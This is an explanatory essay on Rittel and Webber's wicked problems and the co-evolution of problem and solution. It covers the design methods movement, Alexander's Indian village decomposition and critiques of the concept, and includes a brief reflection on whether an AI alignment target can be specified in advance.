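# Wicked Problems and the Co-evolution of Problem and Solution

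## What is a wicked problem?

A wicked problem is a planning problem with no definitive formulation, no stopping rule and no agreed test of success. Rittel and Webber (1973) gave the phrase its standard meaning in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at the University of California, Berkeley. They held that nearly all questions of public policy are wicked, from the location of a freeway to the rate of a tax. Design researchers hold a closely related view of their own field. They think a designer often cannot state a problem fully until she has tried out some solutions, so the problem and the solution develop together. If that is right, choosing how to state the problem is part of the design work, and it is harder for one group to decide what to aim for and another to deliver it.

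### The slow elevator

People usually think of problem solving as two steps, stating the problem and then solving it. Rittel and Webber found this view in every systems engineering textbook of their day, as a list of phases that began with understanding the problem, went on to gathering and analysing information, and ended with working out a solution. *Abstracting and formalising the design co-evolution model* (Gero, Kannengiesser and Crilly, 2022) reports that many descriptions of design still take this form. The view is accurate enough for a good deal of work, such as reading an equation and then solving it.

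A story that management teachers have told for decades shows how the picture can fail. Benjamin (2020), in *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy…*, reproduces the version that the management theorist Russell Ackoff published in 1999. The tenants of a large office building complain about the elevators. Consultants measure the average wait, find it too long, and consider more elevators, faster elevators, and computer controls. None of these proves satisfactory, and the engineers declare the problem unsolvable. A psychologist in the building's personnel department then suggests that the trouble is boredom, and proposes putting mirrors in the elevator lobbies to give people something to look at while they wait. The complaints stop, and some tenants congratulate the management on the improved service.

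The usual versions of the story don't name the building, and the details vary. *Defining the problem of elevator waiting times* (Signal v. Noise, 2008), which excerpts a book on education, sets it in New York, where the tenants threaten to break their leases and the building is too old for any engineering remedy to be worth the cost. One reader of that post had heard that a mirror salesman thought of the solution. The story is therefore a teaching tale, not evidence of how often such things happen. It shows how much people accept along with a problem statement. Anyone who accepts "the elevators are too slow" has also accepted a measure (seconds of waiting) and a short list of remedies worth pricing. Mirrors don't shorten the wait, so they become an answer only once somebody replaces that measure with another, such as the number of complaints.

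The engineers in the story may not have been wrong. In *Are You Solving the Right Problems?*, Wedell-Wedellsborg (2017) points out that a new lift would probably work. He adds that the problem could also be too many people wanting the lift at the same hour, which staggered lunch breaks would remedy, and he doubts that there is a single "real" problem. Several readers of the Signal v. Noise post objected that the tenants had asked for faster lifts and were given mirrors to look at themselves in. The objection has some force, because whether the mirrors solved the problem depends on whether the problem was the waiting or the complaining, and a tenant and a landlord might well disagree about that.

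### Frames, spaces and co-evolution

A frame is a way of seeing a situation that fixes what the problem is, what counts as relevant and what would count as success. Motor speed is one frame for the tenants' complaints, and boredom is another. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the elevator story to introduce the idea and warns against confusing reframing with rewording. To reframe "the elevators are too slow", a designer has to change what the problem is about, not just polish the sentence. The brief, the statement of wants that a designer receives at the start, usually already contains a frame, whether or not the client chose it deliberately.

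Researchers who study design sort the ideas in play into two collections. The problem space contains the needs, requirements, constraints and criteria under consideration, and the solution space contains the candidate designs under consideration. In the tenants' building the problem space might at first hold a shorter wait, a budget and the age of the shafts, while the solution space holds a stronger motor and an extra car. (Both phrases have other uses. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, meant by "problem space" the states and moves that a solver searches, and Wedell-Wedellsborg means by "solution space" a cluster of remedies that share one assumption about what is wrong.)

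Co-evolution is the process in which work on solutions changes the problem, and the changed problem changes the solutions. Dorst and Cross (2001), who recorded industrial designers at work, describe creative design in *Creativity in the design process* as developing and refining the problem's formulation together with ideas for solving it, rather than settling the problem first. Maher and Tang, in *Co-evolution as a computational and cognitive model of design*, turn this idea into a procedure for a computer. It searches a space of possible problems and a space of possible solutions in parallel, and judges what it finds in each by the current contents of the other.

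The elevator story is an imperfect example of this because the problem influences the solution, but no solution changes the problem. In the New York telling, the psychologist first wonders why people mind a wait of only a few minutes, settles on boredom, and then thinks of mirrors. Gero and colleagues offer an example with influence in both directions. A race-car designer wants to raise the car's average speed around a track. She narrows this to the problem of faster acceleration and thinks of a more powerful engine. Then she thinks of better brakes, which don't improve acceleration and so don't solve the problem she is working on. But they would let the driver brake later into the corners, which also raises the average speed. She now works on late braking, a problem she did not have until she thought of better brakes.

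Gero and colleagues count an episode as co-evolution only if it contains at least one step from problem to solution and at least one from solution to problem. They complain that other researchers use the word loosely, sometimes just for a designer's attention moving back and forth. Only the stricter sense bears on whether anyone can settle a problem in advance, because a designer can look back and forth between a brief and sketches without changing the brief.

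### Where the name came from

In 1967 C. West Churchman, a systems theorist at Berkeley, ran a weekly NASA-funded seminar on how the methods of the space programme could help with the problems of cities. Rittel came to one session and presented a list of differences between social and scientific problems. That December Churchman described the idea in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a guest editorial for the journal *Management Science*. He credited Rittel with the term, though according to a later recollection Churchman himself supplied the word "wicked" when he heard the list. The editorial defines wicked problems as social problems that are ill-formulated, with confusing information, many clients and decision makers who hold conflicting values, and ramifications that are hard to trace through the whole system. Rittel did not tell the seminar how many problems fall into this class,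 but Churchman got the impression that it excluded only play, "nursery school, academia and the like".

The word "wicked" can be misread as a moral judgment. Churchman somewhat encouraged this reading when he wrote of the "mischievous and even evil quality" of these problems, by which he meant that proposed solutions often turn out worse than the symptoms. Rittel and Webber, whose paper grew out of a December 1969 talk, rejected the moral reading. They used "wicked" in a sense close to malignant (like a growth), vicious (like a circle), tricky (like a leprechaun) or aggressive (like a lion), without implying ill will. They did, however, think it morally wrong for a planner to treat a wicked problem as though it were a tame one.

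Churchman proposed the principle that whoever tames part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, does wrong. He conceded that most management scientists would find this ridiculous, since their teachers had told them to work only on feasible problems. He worried that partial solutions would deceive people. An analyst solves a manageable piece of the problem and leaves the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager. The analyst may say honestly that the rest is still untamed, but after months of expensive data collection and a large computer program, the manager will probably believe that most of the problem is under control.

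Rittel and Webber contrast wicked problems with tame ones, which have a settled statement and a settled test of success. Their examples of tame problems are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. Simon's closely related concept of a "well-structured problem" has a definite test for solutions and a describable set of states and moves. Tame problems can still be hard. A chess problem can defeat a strong player, but she knows throughout what she is looking for and would know if she had found it.

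### The ten properties

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, often with a tame problem alongside for comparison. The numbers are theirs.

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Take poverty. If poverty means low income, the cause may lie in a weak regional economy or in workers' lack of skills. If it is skills, the schools become part of the problem, and someone has to say what is wrong with the schools. Bad health may belong in the statement too, or where people live. Each addition already points towards a treatment, which is why, on their argument, nobody can complete the statement before thinking of the solutions. An equation comes with everything the solver needs, provided he knows his mathematics.

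2. Wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player who has found the mate in five is finished. A planner working on poverty can always follow the chains of cause and effect a little further and do a little better. He stops for reasons that have nothing to do with the problem: he runs out of time, or money, or patience.

3. Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false. A second chemist can check the structure that the first one proposes, and normally the two will agree. When a city picks a route for a freeway, the commuters, the shopkeepers and the people who live along the route may all judge the choice, and none of them has the power to lay down the rule for judging it. They will differ with their interests and their values, and their verdicts will sound like "better", "worse" or "good enough".

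4. No test can settle how good a solution is, either straight away or in the end. The consequences of a plan go on spreading for years, through lives that nobody can trace in full. Suppose that the freeway shortens the drive to work in its first year and by its tenth has emptied the shops downtown. A verdict in the first year would have been premature. So might a verdict in the tenth.

5. Every solution is a one-shot operation. A city cannot put up a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. The money is gone, and many people have already rearranged their lives around the road. Pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adulthood. Every attempt to undo the damage raises wicked problems of its own, whereas a lost game of chess seldom matters to anyone outside it.

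6. Nobody can list all the potential solutions, or all the permissible moves. The rules of chess cover every situation on the board. For street crime Rittel and Webber toss out a string of candidates, not all of them in earnest: disarm the police, repeal the laws that make certain acts crimes, try moral rearmament, shoot all the criminals, give would-be thieves free loot. Which of these are out of bounds is a matter of judgment, and so is whether to go on looking for more.

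7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco in many ways, and its planners would still be unwise to copy San Francisco's solutions, because differences in commuters' habits or in where people live may outweigh every similarity in the layout. The claim goes beyond the truism that no two problems are identical. An overlooked difference may always turn out to be the decisive one, and so planners cannot sort wicked problems into classes and keep a method for each. Part of the skill lies in "not knowing too early which type of solution to apply".

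8. Every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another problem. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, or of wealth, or of permissiveness, or of a general moral decay. Logic does not fix the level at which to tackle it. A planner who goes too high gets a problem so general that he can hardly act on it. If he goes too low, even success may do harm: an organisation that computerises an administrative process saves money and may find itself harder to restructure afterwards. People also tend to see problems on a level below their own. A police chief, asked about the problems of the police, will probably want better hardware.

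9. A wicked problem has many possible explanations, and the choice among them determines the remedy. Too few police, too many police, too many guns and inadequate laws can each "explain" street crime, and each suggests a different programme. Evidence seldom forces the choice. Suppose that a city hires more officers, that arrests go up, and that offences go up as well, slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Someone who believes in policing can reply that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that criminals have come in from elsewhere, or that it is too early to tell. Rittel and Webber think it only a mild exaggeration that everybody picks the explanation that best fits his intentions and the actions open to him.

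10. The planner has no right to be wrong. In science, on the philosopher Karl Popper's account, researchers offer hypotheses for others to refute, and nobody blames the author of a hypothesis that fails. A physicist whose prediction does not come off has still done her job. A planner whose housing scheme makes its residents miserable has not, and he answers to them for it.

These properties overlap considerably. Rittel and Webber derive the second partly from the first, and the ninth seems to restate the first in terms of causes rather than descriptions. But a problem can have some of the properties without having them all. Building a large dam is practically irreversible, which gives it property 5, yet two engineers can check the same calculation of whether the dam will hold and agree on the result. Rittel and Webber present all ten as properties of every planning problem, so they don't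 say what to call a problem that has only some of them.

Later readers may be surprised that Rittel and Webber, in explaining property 5, classed mechanical engineering design as tame, along with mathematics, chess and puzzles, because people in these fields can try things out without penalty. They were writing about public planning, including schools, roads, crime and taxes. The claim that designing a litter bin or a piece of software is also a wicked problem goes beyond theirs and needs its own support.

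### The question about AI

Rittel and Webber recall that systems analysts of the 1960s learned to ask what a system does as well as what it is made of, and then faced the hardest question, "What should these systems do?" AI developers face that question about their own products. Two goals they might set themselves are intent alignment and value alignment. Under intent alignment, an AI system should try to do what its principal wants, the principal being the person or organisation it acts for. Under value alignment, it should act on values that are right or widely acceptable, and not only on its principal's wishes. For either goal, it would be very convenient to separate choosing the target from hitting it. Philosophers, legislators or the public could argue about the target. Engineers could measure how far their systems fell short of it and improve them, without taking sides on moral questions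 where their training gives them no special authority. When a system behaved badly, people could find out whether the target was wrong or the engineers had missed it. Technical work could even start before the moral argument was over, as long as the methods for hitting one target also worked for another. According to Rittel and Webber, planners once had something like this arrangement. In the early industrial age, people agreed fairly easily on what the problems were, so they could hand the work to the technically skilled and trust them to finish it. Whether AI developers can have the same arrangement depends largely on whether anyone can say what an AI system should do before seeing what it does.

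## Why did design methodologists give up on systematic optimisation?

In September 1962 engineers, architects and industrial designers met in London to work out how designers could work more systematically. Historians usually date the design methods movement from this conference. Its members hoped to establish a design's requirements before anyone drew it, and then to apply logic, mathematics and the new computers to those requirements. By 1977 two of the movement's founders had disowned it. Both had tried harder than almost anyone to settle design problems in advance, and they left a detailed record of their attempt.

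John Christopher Jones, who had studied engineering at Cambridge and worked in industry, edited the conference papers with D. G. Thornley. Their full title, as given in Monoskop's *John Chris Jones*, includes "Systematic and Intuitive Methods", and Jones did not want to abolish intuition. He hoped to free designers' imaginations by having them write requirements down instead of carrying them in their heads. His method had three stages. In analysis, the designer lists all the requirements and turns them into performance specifications. In synthesis, she finds ways of meeting each specification and combines them with as little compromise as possible. In evaluation, she checks how well the candidate designs meet the specifications before choosing one. Bruce Archer, at the Royal College of Art in London, developed a similar procedure for industrial designers.

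The most ambitious version of systematic optimisation came from Christopher Alexander, an architect who had trained as a mathematician. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, Alexander (1964) argued that design problems had become too complex for designers to handle. He compared planning a town for a million people to finding the seventh root of a fifty-digit number in one's head. He thought that designers who could not cope relied on whatever information they happened to find and hid the gaps behind artistic individuality.

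Alexander did not expect a computer to do the designing. He wrote that a machine can pick a solution only if someone can generate the alternatives in symbols and state the tests in the same symbols, and for buildings nobody could do either. He even denied that design is an optimisation problem in the usual sense. A kettle, for example, has to hold enough water but gains little by holding as much as possible. His computer program instead optimised how to divide a large problem into small ones.

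### The Indian village

Alexander's procedure starts with a boundary between the form, which the designer may change, and the context, which she must accept. He knew that this boundary was open to argument. A designer who decides that a kettle is the wrong way to heat water may soon be redesigning the whole house. But Alexander could not see how to handle several boundaries at once, so he fixed one and admitted that the choice was probably arbitrary.

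The designer then lists possible misfits, the ways the form could fail to suit its context. Alexander preferred misfits because people notice what goes wrong, such as a kitchen that is hard to clean, much more readily than what goes right. Hardly anyone can describe a house that fits. He wanted the items small and specific because broad headings such as "acoustics" lead architects back to old habits of thought. His main example was the reorganisation of a village of six hundred people in rural India, for which he listed 141 requirements. These included sweet drinking water, protection of crops from monkeys, access to a bus, and a rule that house doors should not face south. *Using networks to design an Indian village* (2021) notes that he had already presented this example at the 1962 conference.

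Next the designer marks which requirements interact, meaning that what she does about one makes the other easier or harder to meet. For example, villagers treat cattle as sacred and let them wander, which makes it harder to provide for animal traffic. Family solidarity makes it easier, because relatives group their houses in compounds and the cattle then need fewer entrances. Richard Gabriel, a computer scientist who tried to reproduce the whole exercise, reports about 1,400 such links between the village's requirements in *Dawning Insights in Early Christopher Alexander* (2023).

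The computer's job was to split this network into groups with few links between them. Alexander scored a split with a formula that comes to this:

R = (N × c − l × p) / √(p × (N − p))

Here N is the number of possible pairs of requirements, l is the number of links, p is the number of pairs the split separates, and c is the number of links it cuts. If the links were placed at random, a split would cut about l × p / N of them. R is negative when a split cuts fewer than that, and the best split has the lowest R. The denominator makes R comparable between even and lopsided splits.

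Suppose six requirements form two triangles joined by a single link, so that 7 of the 15 possible pairs are linked. Separating the triangles cuts 1 link, where about 4 would be expected by chance, and scores −6.5. Separating one requirement that is not on the joining link from the other five cuts 2 links and scores only −0.7. The program split the requirements into two groups at random, moved one requirement at a time between them for as long as the score improved, and then split each group in the same way.

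Alexander divided the village's requirements into four large groups and twelve small ones. For each small group he drew a diagram of a physical arrangement that would satisfy it, then combined the diagrams, following the tree of groups back up to the whole village. One group covered the sacredness of cattle, their diseases, the marketing of milk, famine and malnutrition. For this he drew a single control point that all the cattle would pass through, with a disinfecting hoof bath and a dairy. He admitted, however, that three of the seven requirements in one farming group, including respect for traditional practices, had "little discernible physical implication".

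### The trouble with the list

Alexander saw that his list was a weak point. He wrote that a list of everything good fit requires is "potentially endless", and gave the example of matching a button. One would have to specify its size and colour, but also that it should not be made of paper or carry an enormous electric charge. In practice the designer writes down whatever seems most likely to go wrong. Her list can never be called complete, and another designer would write a different one.

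But in the village example, Alexander stated that the list contained all the pertinent misfits, and he described the kind of tree his method produces as a complete structural description of the problem. The procedure works only if something like this is true, because the score depends on every requirement and every link. A requirement that turns up during the drawing may change the groups and leave the designer with diagrams for groups that no longer exist. She can add the new requirement and run the program again, but then she is using drawings to find out what the requirements are instead of listing them all first.

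This seems to have happened in the village. Alexander justified the central dairy by explaining that farmers who milked their cows at home and pooled the milk would adulterate it. Gabriel points out that none of the 141 requirements concerns adulteration. Alexander may have known about it all along from his time in India, but he brought this fact, which helped shape the design, into the argument only when he had a particular dairy in mind.

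Elsewhere in the book he came close to describing co-evolution. He wrote that a good diagram adds to the designer's understanding of the specification it is meant to meet, and that engineers understood the aerodynamics of the wing only after aeroplanes had been flying for some time. But his procedure has no step for revising the list in light of this new understanding.

Philip Steadman of University College London, who was enthusiastic about the book when it came out, thinks the fault is more fundamental than missing items. A designer cannot imagine a misfit unless she already has some form in mind. A spring-driven clock, for example, needs an escapement to release the spring's energy in regular steps, but an electric clock doesn't, so she can't list a clock's detailed misfits until she has chosen what will drive it. Alexander had a partial answer, since he said openly that the list and the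 links record how one designer sees the problem. In his example, a kettle's capacity conflicts with the need to save storage space only until somebody thinks of heating water as it leaves the tap. But he had introduced the method to correct designers' preconceptions, and this answer means that the method starts from them.

The computing had separate problems. Gabriel could not reproduce the published groups with Alexander's programs or with modern algorithms. This is weak evidence against the method, because the printed table of links contains 50 clerical errors. Stronger evidence comes from a later experiment, in which Gabriel ran his own version of the program a hundred times on one of the four large groups and got seventy different divisions. They all tied on the first split and differed further down. This counts against Alexander's claims that every problem has one division especially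 proper to it and that his techniques found very stable answers.

Alexander himself soon found faults in his method. In a research report on his later programs, he wrote that repeatedly splitting a problem in two led to "mistakes", and that the most natural groups often overlap, whereas his earlier program had put each requirement in exactly one group. He then wrote programs that allowed overlaps, and in his 1965 essay "A City Is Not a Tree" he attacked planners who divide cities into separate compartments. Better software could handle overlapping groups, but it could not supply a requirement that nobody had thought of yet.

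### Planning as argument

Horst Rittel concluded that planners needed a different kind of method. Rittel and Webber called the systems approach of the military and space programmes, with its fixed sequence of phases, "first generation". It relied heavily on operations research, the mathematical study of how to choose the best course of action. To optimise, an analyst needs a set of possible solutions, a set of constraints, and a measure of performance. Before she can calculate the best route for a freeway, for example, someone has to decide whether the families in its path count as a cost, as a constraint, or not at all. Operations research is usable only after someone has tamed the problem by making such decisions. For Rittel and Webber, these decisions are the wicked part of the problem and probably matter more than the search that follows.

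They wanted a second generation of methods that would treat planning as an argument, in which an "image of the problem and of the solution emerges gradually among the ..." as they make judgments and criticise one another's. Rittel and Werner Kunz had already designed a tool for this in 1970, the issue-based information system (IBIS), which people can use on paper to record a debate. An issue is a question in dispute, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or opposes a position. Any of these can raise a new issue. The debate continues until one side persuades the other or the participants settle the matter by a formal procedure, such as a vote.

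The village milk example would fit easily into an IBIS. "Where should the villagers milk their cows?" is an issue, and "at a central dairy" is one position. The risk of adulteration is an argument for it. An argument against it is that owners want their cattle close to the house, which Alexander reported when explaining why a communal cattle shed would not work. Someone might then raise a new issue by asking who would run the dairy. Nobody has to think of adulteration at the start, because people can add a consideration whenever a proposal brings it to mind.

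An IBIS also neither produces designs nor shows which argument should prevail, and a long debate can leave a very large record. Practitioners did take it up. The contents lists in the Design Research Society's *Design Methods Group DRS Journal (1973-1979)* include a whole issue of instructions from 1977, with one article on running an IBIS for a research and development project. But *"Models of Man" in Design Thinking* (Bousbaci, 2008) quotes the design researcher Nigel Cross, who judged that second-generation methods, like those of the first, had "met with only moderate success". Rittel may have been right about why the older methods failed without having found one that worked much better.

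### Why Alexander and Jones left

In his preface to the 1971 paperback of his own book, Alexander renounced "the whole idea of design methods as a subject of study" because he thought it absurd to study designing without practising it. He described people who did so as mostly frustrated designers with "no sap in them". In an interview that year, which Gabriel quotes, his advice about the field was to "forget the whole thing".

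Alexander kept more of the book than his tone suggests, and he did not say that problems are impossible to state in advance. He still believed in small, independent diagrams, each resolving one set of conflicting needs, which he now called patterns. He dropped the mathematics for finding them, and now thought a designer could find them one at a time by thinking about the needs involved and the conflicts between them. He complained that readers had made a cult of the method and missed the diagrams. The preface does not compare designers who used the method with designers who did not, so it is better evidence of what Alexander had come to value than of how well the method worked.

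Jones's doubts were closer to Rittel's. In his 1970 book *Design Methods* he conceded that there was little evidence that anyone had used the new methods successfully, even their inventors. Solving for Pattern's *John Chris Jones* (2012) quotes his explanation that designing is hard because designers must use present information to predict a future that "will not come about unless their predictions are correct". A planner who lays out a suburb around the private car predicts that its residents will drive, and once the suburb exists they have to. The design then partly creates the needs it serves. In a passage that the Open University quotes, Jones himself called it "nonsense to think of designing as the satisfaction of existing requirements", because people's needs keep changing.

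By 1977, when he published "How my thoughts about design methods have changed during the years", he objected to the spirit of the whole enterprise. He disliked its machine language, its behaviourism (the habit of describing people only by their outward responses) and its constant effort to fit all of life into a logical framework. This complaint could apply even to a method that produced good designs.

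### Where systematic methods survived

Many others kept working on systematic methods. In the years after Alexander's preface, the same journal published instructions for weighing multiple objectives and for generating ideas systematically, and a paper on designing industrial buildings with mathematical models. The 1979 article "Methods and Models: Alive and Well" described the work at Strathclyde.

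Engineers kept more of the systematic method than other designers did. Gerhard Pahl and Wolfgang Beitz published their German textbook *Konstruktionslehre* in 1977, the year of Jones's article, and it later became a standard work in English as *Engineering Design*. Their procedure is recognisably the one from 1962. The designer draws up a requirements list that separates demands from wishes, breaks the machine's overall function into sub-functions, finds a physical principle for each, combines the principles, and evaluates the combinations. But Pahl and Beitz also tell the designer to update the list during the work and return to earlier steps when necessary. They gave up the idea that the list is finished before designing starts, which is also the part of the 1962 programme that the village example most clearly undermines. Neither the example nor the two renunciations gives engineers much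 reason to stop listing requirements or dividing up a large job.

Such methods work best where the requirements don't change. In Alexander's 1964 example, if the widest cars are six feet across and drivers at a certain speed need another two and a half feet on each side, then a lane should be eleven feet wide. An engineer can calculate this and be fairly sure of it without building a trial road. The answer holds as long as the cars and the speed stay the same and the town still wants the road.

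## Does the argument for wicked problems hold?

Rittel and Webber did more than complain about engineers' methods. For the first of their ten properties, that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, they gave an argument. If it is sound, no amount of care will produce a complete brief. It runs roughly like this:

1. A definitive formulation contains all the information a solver needs to understand the problem and solve it.
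2. Which information she needs depends on the solutions she has in mind.
3. A definitive formulation would therefore have to cover the information relevant to every conceivable solution.
4. Nobody can list every conceivable solution to a planning problem.
5. So nobody can write a definitive formulation of a planning problem before working on solutions.

The reasoning is valid, but it proves more than Rittel and Webber seem to have wanted. If nobody can ever list all the solutions, nobody can write a definitive formulation of the problem, even after the work is done. Yet they also wrote that "the problem can't be defined until the solution has been found", which suggests that a planner who found a solution could then define the problem.

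The step about information needs repair too, because it also applies to tame problems. A chemist working out the structure of an unknown compound, one of their own tame examples, chooses her next measurement according to the structure she suspects, so the information she needs depends on the solution she has in mind, just as a planner's does. But she has a test for that solution from the start, since the right structure must account for all the measurements. To distinguish planning from chemistry, the argument has to cover the information people use to judge a solution as well as the information they use to find one.

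This stronger premise is often true. For instance, the risk of adulterated milk mattered to Alexander's village design only once he was considering where the farmers should milk their cows. But it doesn't follow that every new solution brings new criteria. Nobody can list all the numbers that might solve an equation, but we can still check any number against it. Similarly, a city council can require that any measure against crime be lawful, which rules out shooting all the criminals even if nobody foresaw that proposal. However, people have to work out what general criteria mean in each new case. If the council asked for fewer thefts and somebody suggested giving would-be thieves the goods for free, the measure might well meet the request, and the council would discover that it had wanted something else.

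Tom Ritchey, a consultant on group decision-making, thinks the demand for an inventory of solutions is less hopeless than it sounds. In *Wicked Problems – Modelling Social Messes with Morphological Analysis* (2013), he describes workshops where participants choose the main dimensions of a problem and give each a few possible values. A solution is any combination of one value from each dimension, so six dimensions with five values each give 15,625 combinations. The participants then compare the values two at a time, which takes 375 judgments in this case, and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair. Ritchey reports that this can eliminate 90 or even 99 per cent of the combinations. He is promoting his own method, but it does produce an inventory that people can inspect and argue over. The inventory is complete only for the dimensions they chose. If the elevator consultants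 had chosen the number of cars, motor speed and type of control, none of their combinations would have included a mirror.

### Setting up the optimisation

Rittel and Webber thought that the wicked part of using an optimisation model is setting it up, and an invented example shows why. A city wants the cheapest freeway and counts each displaced family as a cost of p dollars. Route A costs $100 million and displaces 400 families. Route B costs $130 million and displaces 50. The totals are 100 million + 400p for A and 130 million + 50p for B, so A is cheaper if p is below about $86,000 and B is cheaper if it is above. The arithmetic is easy once p is chosen, but the council could spend a year choosing it. Some councillors may refuse to put a price on displacement at all and demand a limit of 200 families instead, which rules out A however much money it saves.

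An operations researcher can fairly reply that she doesn't have to choose p. She can give both totals and the crossover point to the council, which has the authority to decide. This works well for a disagreement that everybody knows about, but less well when somebody proposes a tunnel that costs $180 million and displaces nobody. By her formula, the tunnel is the best option once p passes $1 million, but the formula has no term for exhaust fumes from the ventilation shafts, because the surface routes had no shafts. She can add the term now, though nobody could reasonably have asked her for it before the tunnel was proposed.

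### Three claims about poverty

Rittel and Webber used the example of poverty to support three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that formulating a wicked problem and conceiving a solution are identical. They also held a weaker claim, that a complete formulation requires knowledge of the solutions. The weakest, which might be all a reader takes from them, is that people usually state a problem better once they have tried some solutions.

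Rittel and Webber defended their claim that formulating a wicked problem is the same as solving it by arguing that every specification of the problem specifies a direction for treatment. But a direction is not yet a solution. Two officials can agree that unemployed workers lack skills and still disagree about whether to fund evening classes or pay employers to train them. One remedy can also address two different problems, as free school meals do for people worried about nutrition and people worried about truancy. Medicine also has counterexamples. Researchers identified the gene behind Huntington's disease in 1993, but for three decades afterwards doctors had no treatment that slowed it.

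The poverty example counts against the claim that finding the problem is the same as finding the solution. Rittel and Webber suppose that poor mental health services are part of the problem, then that the services lack community centres, then that treatment in the centres is inadequate, and finally that the staff need better training. If the claim were true, they could have stopped at the first step. They could go on only because each statement of the problem left the remedy open. Brian Head, in *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (2019), compares people who blame poverty on individuals' lack of skill and motivation, and so favour training, with people who blame the economy and favour income support and employment programmes. Head calls the definition of a problem "very closely tied" to the type of solution, and the poverty example can't support a much stronger claim than that.

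The example better supports the claim that a complete formulation requires knowledge of the solutions. The question of how well community centres treat their patients arises only after someone has proposed community centres. But completeness is a very high standard. An engineer can't list everything relevant to every conceivable bracket either, yet she can design one from a page of loads and dimensions. In practice, an incomplete brief matters only if the missing considerations would change the choice of design, and Rittel and Webber offer no way of telling how often they would.

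As for the modest claim, nobody in the poverty example carries out a remedy. The planner only thinks about remedies, although this is a quick way to try them out, and it does raise questions he would not otherwise have asked. Researchers have to watch people work to find out whether this usually improves a planner's statement of the problem. It may not always do so. The police chief who wants better hardware already has a solution in mind, and it has probably narrowed his view of the problem.

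### Is there a class of wicked problems?

Many critics have attacked the category of wicked problems rather than this argument. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), the policy scholars Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe reject the category altogether and replace wickedness with "problematicity", the mostly political distance between the people inquiring into a problem. In *The politicality of problem structuring*, they argue that a problem is somebody's judgment about the gap between how things are and how they ought to be, so problems do not divide into two natural kinds with fixed properties. The same problem may look unstructured one year and structured a few years later, and then a surprise or a shift in power may make it look unstructured again.

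Hoppe and Turnbull sort problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on values. A problem is structured if both are high and unstructured if both are low. In between, people may agree on their aims without knowing what would achieve them, or they may know what each measure would do and still want different things. This improves on Rittel and Webber's list, which mixes ignorance with disagreement. Their point that one group's solution can be another group's problem holds whether or not anyone can list the solutions. A commuter who wants a freeway and a householder whose home is in its path might each state their problem completely and still disagree about whether to build it.

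But political distance can't explain everything that Rittel and Webber noticed. A designer working alone, with no opponents, can still discover a new requirement by drawing a dairy, and negotiation can't make a finished freeway cheap to remove. Turnbull and Hoppe have good grounds for denying that wickedness is a fixed property of certain problems, but the argument about incomplete formulations doesn't depend on that claim.

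### Science, engineering and experiments

In *De lömska lömska problemen* (2025), written in Swedish, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos also criticise Rittel and Webber's picture of science. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* summarises their criticism in English. Arrhenius and Roussos think Rittel and Webber mistook a simplified 1960s model of engineering for science. Natural scientists, too, face problems that are hard to define and have no clear test. One example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The way researchers model it has large moral and political consequences, even though it looks like a purely technical quantity. Newman and Head's *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* also questions the division between social and technical problems, using three cases in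 which scientific knowledge is central.

Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker went further and denied that science and design differ in kind. As Clark (2015) summarises their 2013 article, they trace wickedness to people's limited minds and resources, the entangled consequences of their actions, and their conflicting values. Scientists have limited minds and resources too, so they should also meet wicked problems. In *Science and design*, Galle and Kroes were unconvinced by the case for treating the two as one kind of activity. They closed the exchange with *Science and design revisited*, which looked for places where the two sides had talked past each other.

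Even if Farrell and Hooker are right, the argument about formulations still holds, and it applies to more people than Rittel and Webber thought. But Rittel and Webber presented the impossibility of stating a problem completely almost as a point of logic. If it instead comes largely from limited time, memory and knowledge, a planner with more of these can write a fuller statement, though more knowledge would not by itself settle a conflict of values.

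Arrhenius and Roussos's strongest evidence against the argument comes from economics. Rittel and Webber had declared that the search for scientific bases for social policy "is bound to fail", but in 2019 Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo shared the Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. A defender can correctly answer that such experiments compare remedies by an outcome somebody has already chosen. An experiment might establish that tutors raise test scores more than textbooks do, but not that test scores were the right thing to raise. The defender still has to concede that planners can learn by trial and error, which Rittel and Webber had denied. A government can test a programme in a few districts before extending it, although it can't undo the effects on the pupils in those districts.

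### Overuse and degrees of wickedness

Scopus lists fewer than ten papers a year on wicked problems up to 2001 and more than two hundred in 2017. In *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) argue that this popularity has led to overuse and "conceptual stretching". Guy Peters, a political scientist, admits that he stretched the concept himself when he called food policy wicked. He now says that although people disagree about genetically modified crops, it is clear that the underlying problem is how to grow enough safe and nutritious food and that success means people have enough to eat. He thinks few problems would qualify as wicked if they had to have all ten properties. Arrhenius and Roussos similarly complain that the list of properties is so vague that it could make either all social problems wicked or almost none, depending on how broadly it is read.

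Peters's example is open to dispute, because someone who cares about small farmers' livelihoods would not accept that the food problem is solved once everyone has eaten. Peters grants that others may disagree, and notes that nobody has clear rules for deciding whether a problem has a given property. Without such rules, it is no easier for critics to show that the label is misapplied than for enthusiasts to show that it fits.

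Attempts to measure wickedness have run into the same trouble. In a preliminary survey, Peters asked experts on politics and government to rate environmental and social policy problems. They rated both at about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, although much of the literature treats climate change as the standard example of wickedness. The experts may have been rating difficulty instead. *On the social and cognitive dimensions of wicked environmental problems* (2021) uses statistics to study how researchers produce knowledge about such problems. It places the problems on a spectrum and suggests that research on a wicked problem may fail to settle because new work doesn't build on earlier work. This is at best indirect evidence about the problem, since researchers can also ignore one another's work on a well-understood question.

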